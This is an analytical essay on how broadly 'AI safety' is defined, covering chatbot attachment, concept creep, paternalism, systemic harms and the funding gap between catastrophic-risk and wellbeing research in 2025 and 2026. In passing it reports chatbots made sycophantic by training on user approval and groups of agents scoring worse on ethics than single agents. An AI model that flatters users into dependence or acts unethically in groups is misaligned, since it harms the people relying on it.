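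Assessing risk one user at a time misses the danger of many people being harmed at once. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that routine changes to a chatbot, or its closure, can hurt people who depend on it emotionally. Roughly 1.2 million people show heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. Suppose each had a 1% chance per year of losing their chatbot. If they all used different products that closed independently, about 12,000 would lose a companion each year, at different times. If they all used one product, there would usually be no losses, but in one year out of a hundred all 1.2 million would lose their companion on the same day. Each person's risk and the average number of losses are the same in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm crisis services.

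The York proposal would cover each user's grief but not the effect of everyone grieving at once. It would presumably also exclude the loneliness of people who never use a chatbot but whose friends have stopped calling them.

The exclusion also seems inconsistent with how safety engineers treat pollution. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, mentions the question of whether air pollution is part of car safety. Exhaust from a city's traffic does a lot of damage, though each car contributes little. Fearnley and colleagues accept pollution as a safety concern in transport, even though it too builds up slowly and depends on politics. Regulators manage it partly by limiting each vehicle's emissions, and they could similarly limit how strongly a chatbot encourages attachment.

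One of the proposal's examples also crosses the line. Dora, an automated assistant, phones patients for Britain's National Health Service. If it handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Fearnley and colleagues count this burnout as psychological harm, although it comes from a change in how the hospital divides its work and not from any conversation with Dora. Their line is therefore best understood as a judgement about what assessors can measure now, and it could move as methods improve.

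### Concept creep

Later in 2025, two members of the York group described how the existing definition had changed, rather than recommending one. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to widen over time, vertically to cover milder cases and horizontally to cover new kinds of case.

| Direction | Bullying | AI safety |
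|---|---|---|
| Original meaning | Deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child | Harm to health, property or the environment |
| Vertical creep | Unintended or one-off acts | Anxiety and low mood as well as severe trauma |
| Horizontal creep | Adults at work, abuse online | Algorithmic bias, damage to democracy, human extinction |

Extinction is a recent addition in this table. If the history of AI safety starts with safety engineering, people who want to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophe are defending an earlier expansion of its meaning against a later one. For someone who starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, extinction was the original subject, and slurs and loneliness are the additions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Both histories are accurate, but they describe different communities, and neither determines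 what the field should cover now.

Fearnley and Habli think the wider meaning of "safe" encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to consider how they interact. They also think it could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could mean many things, the writer has to specify which harms the case covers and who would bear the remaining risk.

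The drawbacks of a broad definition are quarrels between factions, vagueness and "safetywashing", which means presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. For instance, if a new model answers medical questions more accurately, its developer could describe the whole improvement as safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies will exploit a narrow definition, while Fearnley and Habli worry about a broad one. Both dangers are real, so the risk of abuse is not a reason to prefer either definition.

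The widening of AI safety also seems to have brought offensive text and wellbeing into the field together. Fearnley and Habli's examples of vertical creep include a proposal that safety benchmarks should cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because such content may affect mental wellbeing.

### Flourishing and the paternalism objection

Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to go beyond preventing harm and pursue "positive alignment", which means developing AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users decide for themselves. They compare current alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, when psychologists concentrated on mental illness and learned a great deal about treating it but couldn't explain what makes a life go well. They describe safety work as providing a "floor without ceiling", because it sets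 out what a model must avoid but not what it should aim for.

They say harm prevention has produced results, since early language models refused almost no harmful requests and current ones refuse more than 97%. People with different values can also agree more easily on what a model should not do than on what a good life involves.

They hope that a model trained to support flourishing would avoid faults like sycophancy without anyone having to list them first. They rely mainly on studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, which are weak evidence about language models. They also make a more immediately useful proposal, to judge a chatbot partly by whether it helps a person finish a task while learning to do it alone. This would detect deskilling that checking the answer would miss.

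Under the Safety Conception, work on flourishing is not AI safety, but the boundary is hard to apply. The same conversations with a chatbot could cause harm or only fail to provide a benefit, depending on what would have happened without them. Suppose a student uses a chatbot for a year and learns nothing. The chatbot has caused harm if the student would otherwise have done the exercises, but it has only failed to provide a benefit if the student would have given up.

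The main objection to building AI for people's wellbeing is paternalism, or overriding people's wishes for their own good. Refusing to chat for another hour protects only the user, who may be an adult who knows the risks and wants to continue, whereas refusing to help build a bomb protects other people. The objection is stronger at scale because a company's default setting could impose one idea of the good life on hundreds of millions of people.

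To guard against paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else imposes. They also want many communities to shape their own models, so that a few companies do not set values for everyone. But a community can be paternalistic too. For example, a teenager in a strict religious town may want a chatbot that the town's leaders would never approve. The paper leaves open when, if ever, an AI should resist what a user says they want.

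In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to provide at least one widely available mode that developers train and test for long-term wellbeing, and to let users decide whether to switch it on. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is really just busy. Each reassuring answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can stop the person from facing the truth.

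*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing chatbots to fiduciaries, people such as lawyers who must put a client's interests first. A company could still try to keep users engaged, but only when that served the users' interests. The chatbot would advise users without acting as a moral authority.

Leaving the choice to users largely meets the paternalism objection, but it may leave much of the harm in place. Just over half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment kept the flattering chatbot when given the choice. The people most attached to a warm chatbot are probably the least likely to switch on a coach. A different default would reach more of them but would be more paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when they are free to choose, and call for audits of these design choices too.

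Keeping the current default isn't neutral either. Companies have trained their models on users' approval, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical 2025 model was already warm enough to encourage attachment. Users didn't choose that level of warmth, and nobody chose it for their long-term good. So although paternalism is a strong objection to forcing a coach on adults, it is a weak reason to leave chatbots as they are.

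### Aligned models in an unsafe society

Laukkonen et al. and Anderson et al. mainly propose ways to build better models. Großmann argues that good models are not enough, even for avoiding harm. He assumes for the sake of argument that a model does exactly what its makers and users intend, then considers what happens when many people and machines act on its outputs.

One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will occur. The police send more officers to the area it picks, those officers observe more crime there, and the new records lead the software to pick the same area again. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately, because nobody records the crimes in the places they have left. Another example is public consultation, where the effort of writing hundreds of comments used to stop most people from submitting them. AI removes that effort, and an office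 set up to read comments from humans may no longer be able to keep up.

Groups of AI agents can go wrong in similar ways. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles behind Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies show that today's alignment training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in groups, a more modest conclusion than his title suggests.

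Großmann argues that people may not recognise a catastrophe in advance, because in a complex society small changes can combine and cross a threshold that nobody foresaw. This is his answer to the possible defence that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophe, not every bad effect of AI. His argument is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, but it doesn't justify doing less of it, and he calls alignment an important form of risk control. The practical disagreement is over timing and resources, because he wants governments and companies to invest now in making institutions more resilient rather than wait for a solution that may never come.

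Großmann and Fearnley and colleagues both start from the problem that assessors can't foresee most harms to society by examining a model. Fearnley and colleagues conclude that safety assessment should leave these harms to others, while Großmann concludes that safety work should continue after release, with people monitoring the effects and adapting to them. Großmann's approach suits mass emotional reliance better, because the harm depends on how many people come to rely on the same product.

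### What a definition can change

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a prominent research agenda with a broad scope. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, and its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all known for warning about catastrophic risk. The agenda lists "mental health and consumer protection" alongside biological weapons and loss of control. It calls for ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, and for trials of mental health effects in which companies release a product gradually, as in clinical trials. Its section on AI agents in the economy covers reliability and security rather than jobs, so the agenda includes harm to wellbeing more clearly than harm to employment.

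The contributors hope that the agenda will "inform research funding", but the agenda itself comes with no money. A definition can influence which papers a conference considers, which experts a government consults and which proposals a foundation will read. For a grant, the steps are

P(funded) = P(eligible) × P(chosen, given that it is eligible)

and a wider definition directly changes only the first. Suppose that a foundation funds 10 of the 100 proposals it receives, then opens its programme to 20 more on wellbeing. If all 120 are equally good and the budget stays the same, wellbeing can expect 10 × 20/120, or about 1.7 grants, and the older subjects lose the same number. The wider definition would then cause a little crowding out of its own. If the reviewers still regard emotional reliance as a soft subject, wellbeing may get nothing.

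Experience also suggests that the stated scope of AI safety only loosely predicts what work gets done. DeepMind researchers listed overreliance on humanlike chatbots as a risk in 2021, but few tests for it followed for years. The British government's AI institute still published research on attachment to chatbots after replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

Definitions matter more when a rule depends on them. The Online Safety Act counts psychological harm as harm, so the platforms it covers have a legal duty to manage the risk of it. OpenAI's promise to let personality problems block a launch could work similarly. If the company keeps that promise, a tester who thinks a new model is too eager to please can delay its release.

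## Grants and research budgets in 2025 and 2026

Some funders reject proposals that fall outside their definition of AI safety before anyone reads them. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, invited people to found new organisations with grants of $200,000 to $200 million or more. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the foundation automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risk from AI. A proposal to measure emotional reliance would therefore be rejected, however good it was.

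### Thirteen funders of AI safety

Manifund runs a website where donors back AI safety projects. It lists 13 funders, including itself, and many of the amounts in the list are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
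| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The total for 2026 is more than three times the total for 2025, but the 2026 figures are largely plans. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, told job applicants that it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026. It has since taken that material down and now says only that it expects the year to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

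Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row because these funders also give to one another. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety and makes its own grants. Even leaving out the four funders that get much of their money from other donors (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) would lower the 2026 total by only $68 million, or less than 4%. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Coefficient's two main donors, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants. Removing that too would bring the reduction to about 5%.

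More of the money may go to work outside AI. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. In 2025, its AI fund provided $324.3 million of its $409.3 million, and a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly provided the other $85.0 million. At the same proportions, about $790 million of the $1 billion would come from the AI fund. Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025, of which Manifund counts $60 million as AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, set up with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.3 million in grants that year. Roughly $29 million of it went to AI, and biosecurity received more than half of the rest. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare and work on democracy.

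Coefficient's public records account for only part of its $1 billion so far. By autumn 2026, its database showed $286.9 million from the two funds for the year. Manifund points out that the database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood, and $10 million for a new institute. These bring the total to about $527 million. To reach $1 billion, Coefficient would need to commit almost as much again by the end of December, unless it has made other large grants missing from the database.

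Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, are harder to check. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, reported that the foundation had promised to give away $1 billion within a year, but that sum also covers life sciences and health. Manifund estimates that $250 million of it is for AI safety. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November 1 it had not published a list of recipients.

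AI resilience includes the effects of AI on young people, so some of this money funds work on harms to wellbeing and society. The foundation supports a Child Mind Institute project to measure young people's mental health while they use chatbots. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, a smaller funder in the table, lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour alongside loss of control. So not all funders who worry about catastrophe exclude wellbeing, although the largest excludes it from its call for new organisations.

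### Money for wellbeing and society

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. It received more than 1,000 applications, which it called "high-quality" (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). The awards ranged from $5,000 to $100,000 (Matias and Epps, *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, 2025). At $100,000 each, $2 million pays for 20 projects, or one application in 50. Funding all 1,000 at that size would have cost $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Trials of emotional reliance may be cheap by AI companies' standards, but many researchers who want to study the subject still can't get the money.

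OpenAI's next call was larger. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announced $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. In November the company added $2 million for a research network on AI and children (EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026)). The network belongs to a coalition that UNICEF launched with France and Spain in July (UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

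Anthropic is spending $5 million on independent, open-source tests of how AI models affect users' wellbeing, including in mental health crises. Grants are typically $500,000 to $1.5 million, and Vota (2026) calculates in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* that the money is enough for three to ten teams. Anthropic wants tests that follow long conversations, involve clinicians and penalise needless refusals as well as harmful replies. These would be much better than single-prompt tests, but they mainly examine the model. A team could meet all these requirements without following any user for a month, whereas OpenAI's call for proposals on teenagers pays for research on the users themselves.

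Google's contribution is much smaller. The University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a $100,000 gift from Google for a project with Carnegie Mellon University on protections for people who use chatbots for company and emotional support. These five company programmes total $14.1 million over about a year.

Anthropic gives far more money to research on jobs than to research on wellbeing. In July 2026, it committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets a usual project size of $5 million to $30 million, so a project at the low end of that range would cost as much as the company's whole wellbeing programme. The fund will pay for trials of retraining, unemployment insurance and guaranteed income. It also invites experiments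 on how new professionals can build expertise if AI does the junior work, which bears directly on deskilling. Most of these studies test remedies, so they may show more about which policies help displaced workers than about how many workers AI displaces.

The largest philanthropic commitment to societal harms is Humanity AI (2026), a joint initiative of ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, which will give $500 million over five years. In September it opened a $10 million call for community-led work on education, jobs and culture, with grants of $75,000 to $1 million. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that are primarily research. Workers organising against AI surveillance could apply, but psychologists running a trial on loneliness probably could not. The other $490 million may come with different rules.

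The OpenAI Foundation has a similar fund for community groups. It gave $40.5 million to 208 local organisations in December 2025 and has committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The first grants were unrestricted, and few recipients are likely to have spent them on research into chatbots.

Brown University leads one of five national AI institutes that share $100 million, with the US National Science Foundation as the main public funder (Brown University, 2025). Brown's institute develops trustworthy AI assistants, especially for sensitive areas of health. An equal share would be $20 million, or about $4 million a year over the five years of work Brown describes. Much of that will presumably go to building better assistants rather than measuring how existing ones affect people.

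The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pay for much American medical research, would be an obvious funder of long studies of users. Harvard Medicine reports that at a congressional hearing, the psychiatrist John Torous pressed for more NIH money for such studies. He also wanted companies to have incentives to share information securely with researchers. Sameer Pujari, the World Health Organization's head of AI, similarly said in 2026 that adoption had "far outstripped investment" in understanding AI's effects on mental health, as quoted in SmarterArticles' blog post *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

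In February 2026 the psychologist Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, now called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which hopes to organise this scattered field. Its supporters include the University of North Carolina, the Center for Humane Technology and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, whose announcement (Fairplay, 2026) named the supporters but gave no budget. In October the coalition gathered psychologists, lawyers, parents and campaigners for an event that *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes as the first annual conference on AI and human psychology. SmarterArticles reports that participants agreed on seven research priorities, including dependence, learning and relationships, and that the coalition plans to coordinate funding opportunities.

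The Future of Life Institute, better known for campaigning on existential risk, was one of the conference's partners. Its involvement is slight evidence that the two causes are not simply rivals. The coalition also describes its literature review as a joint research and advocacy effort, which may help it raise money but could make companies quicker to dismiss its findings.

### How large is the gap?

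The ratio of funding for catastrophic risk to funding for other harms depends heavily on what counts as other harms. The table adds programmes for other harms one group at a time and compares each running total with the $1,852 million that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

| Included | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Five company programmes on wellbeing | $14 million | 131 to 1 |
| Plus an average year of Humanity AI and Brown's institute | $118 million | 16 to 1 |
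| Plus all of Anthropic's economic fund | $318 million | 6 to 1 |

All three ratios are rough. The $1,852 million is what 13 funders expect to give across all their programmes, while the $14 million is the sum of individual calls, one of which opened in 2025. University salaries and general health grants, which appear in none of these rows, also support a great deal of work by psychologists and psychiatrists. Anthropic has not said how quickly it will spend its $200 million, so the last ratio is too low if the fund runs for several years.

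Funders on both sides support both research and advocacy. Humanity AI pays for campaigns and community projects, while the catastrophic-risk funders pay for events, policy work, career advice and shared offices as well as experiments. None of these figures includes what companies and governments spend on their own staff.

The gap between catastrophic-risk and wellbeing funding is too large to be due to these problems alone. Even if only half of the catastrophic-risk money paid for research, and wellbeing research received five times the company programmes' total, the ratio would still be about 13 to 1. The gap for societal harm is much smaller, and one more fund the size of Anthropic's would change it considerably.

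A large funding gap could reflect neglect without any crowding out. Company money for wellbeing research grew while catastrophic-risk funding more than tripled. The big donors probably would not otherwise have paid for studies of lonely chatbot users. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient funds, and the organization grew partly out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its work on global health. If Coefficient gave less to AI safety, malaria prevention might benefit more than psychology.

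Competition for people is more plausible. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. By November 2026 it had made 95 of these grants, totaling $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each on average. A postdoctoral researcher who studies how teenagers use chatbots might well accept such an offer. Whether this reduces wellbeing research depends on what the recipients would have done otherwise, which a list of grants doesn't show.

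### What companies spend on offensive text

Work on content-level harm rarely appears in grant records because companies do most of it themselves, through moderation and model training. The few public figures for spending differ greatly. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a toxicity classifier for ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent around $5 billion on that work in the previous year.

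Neither sum is a budget for research on offensive chatbot replies. OpenAI's contracts paid for labelling but not for the engineers and computing that turned the labels into a product. Meta spent its billions mainly on dealing with what its users post, including fraud and terrorism. The cost of making chatbots polite is somewhere between the two sums, and outsiders have no good way to estimate it more precisely.

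Figures on staff working on the other harms are almost as scarce. The Verge reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's societal impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000, or less than 0.5%. That is a small team for studying a product's effects on the whole of society, though the figure understates the company's effort, because its Safeguards team also works on users' wellbeing and wrote the guidance for applicants to the $5 million programme.

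Companies' spending on catastrophic risk is no more transparent. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its team on controlling superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike later complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, so a public promise of resources is weak evidence of what a team receives.

The best place to look for crowding out would be a department that handles several kinds of harm. OpenAI's mental health grants came from its safety systems organisation, according to OpenAI (2025). That organisation also works on keeping unsafe replies out of released models, so both may have been funded from the same budget. Internal budgets from several years, or a manager's account, could show whether tests of model replies displaced studies of users.

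### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Outsiders can learn more about the British government's institute because ministers announced its aims and several of its grants. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test four subjects: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included psychological harm, manipulation, biased outputs and damage to democracy. This stated scope covered almost everything that critics accused AI safety of leaving out.

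Its first grant programme matched that scope. In May 2024, the institute announced £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", meaning research on how to protect the institutions and services that use AI as well as the models. It ran the programme with UK Research and Innovation, which oversees Britain's research councils. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project.

In February 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said that its work would not change.

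That was partly true. Within a year of the renaming, the institute had published the trial of warm and cold chatbots. Its researchers also led the *Science* study of what makes chatbots politically persuasive. Both subjects, attachment and persuasion, were in the 2023 plan. They may have survived because a government can treat manipulation of its citizens as a security problem more easily than it can a model that ranks job applicants unfairly. The studies are only moderate evidence of continuity, because researchers may have planned them before the name changed.

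Research on bias is the clearest loss, because the government explicitly set it aside. But one extreme kind of harmful content became more prominent, as the renamed institute was to work with the Home Office on crimes that include using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. So neither work on catastrophe nor work on offensive outputs simply replaced everything else.

The institute's grants changed more than its research did. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. The project started with £15 million, and Manifund now puts it at over £27 million, more than three times the amount announced for systemic safety. Much of the increase may be new money, because the backers include Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no public breakdown of their contributions, so it is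 impossible to tell how much came from British taxpayers or whether any of it would otherwise have funded a second round of systemic safety grants.

### When a company pays for research on its own product

In December 2025, J. Nathan Matias, who studies communication at Cornell, and Avriel Epps, a computational social scientist at the University of California, Riverside, accused OpenAI of "grantwashing". They describe this as giving small sums to research that can't succeed because the company withholds what researchers need. They wrote this soon after OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. They compared OpenAI's maximum grant of $100,000 with the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024.

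They were right that $100,000 buys little clinical research, but "doomed to be ineffective" is too strong. The MIT trial of ChatGPT and the trial of a two-week break from AI each paid participants less than $100,000 in total. The larger funding calls of 2026 also resolve much of the complaint about grant size. Detecting a small effect takes about 3,200 people who finish the study. Paying them $100 each, as the MIT trial did, would cost $320,000, leaving $680,000 of a $1 million grant for staff and everything else.

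The complaint about withheld data has held up better. Matias and Epps say the most useful thing OpenAI could share is privacy-protected records of how people use its products. The published terms of the call on teenagers offer money but no such records. Anthropic offers its grantees technical support and access to its models, which help them build tests but don't show what happened to past users.

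A company can also influence the evidence without interfering in any single study, through which projects it funds and which results are published. Suppose it pays for 20 sound studies, and ten find harm while ten find none. If journals publish all ten reassuring studies but only four of the others, a reader will see harm in 4 of 14 studies, or 29%, even though half of the 20 studies found it. This can happen without any researcher lying, for example if some decide that an awkward result isn't worth the trouble of publishing.

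The terms of OpenAI's call on teenagers allow for this problem. Reviewers will judge whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies, and applicants must disclose conflicts of interest. However, the reviewers are a panel of internal experts and advisers, who may prefer studies involving ChatGPT. That preference would be partly justified, since ChatGPT is the product that most needs studying. OpenAI encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require it as a condition of the grant.

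SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) adds that the call doesn't require preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before collecting data so that they can't quietly change the question later. The timetable is another weakness. OpenAI promised decisions by mid-November and wants an interim update in the first three months of 2027. A team that must first get ethical approval and parents' consent could complete a survey by then but learn very little about how teenagers change over time.

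Two other programmes have stronger protections. According to Vota, Anthropic promises not to veto or delay findings, and requires grantees to disclose its funding and release their tests publicly. In the children's research network that OpenAI supports, teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative and inconclusive results. If OpenAI had applied the network's rules to its own call, it would have removed the most serious objection to the call's publication terms.

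Even good rules may not restore trust in research that companies fund. Matias and Epps report that grieving families who blame technology companies for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. This can bias a study, because the families left out may be those with the worst experiences. Courts and policymakers may also doubt an expert whose research the industry financed, even if the research was sound. Professional bodies could face the same problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with the American Psychological Association on AI and young people (OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026)). The association's members include many of the people best qualified to judge OpenAI's products.

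Research on catastrophic risk has conflicts of interest as well. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models its grantees may assess. Some funders try to avoid such conflicts. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

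Matias and Epps favour a proposal by Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the *Science* complaint about AI safety. She suggests that AI companies could follow the Human Genome Project, which set aside 3% to 5% of its annual research budget for independent work on ethical, legal and social questions. OpenAI's three calls on mental health, teenagers and children total $9 million, which is 3% of a $300 million research budget. The company spends many times $300 million on research, so the rule would produce far more money. To deal with the conflict of interest, the company would also have to let someone else choose the studies.
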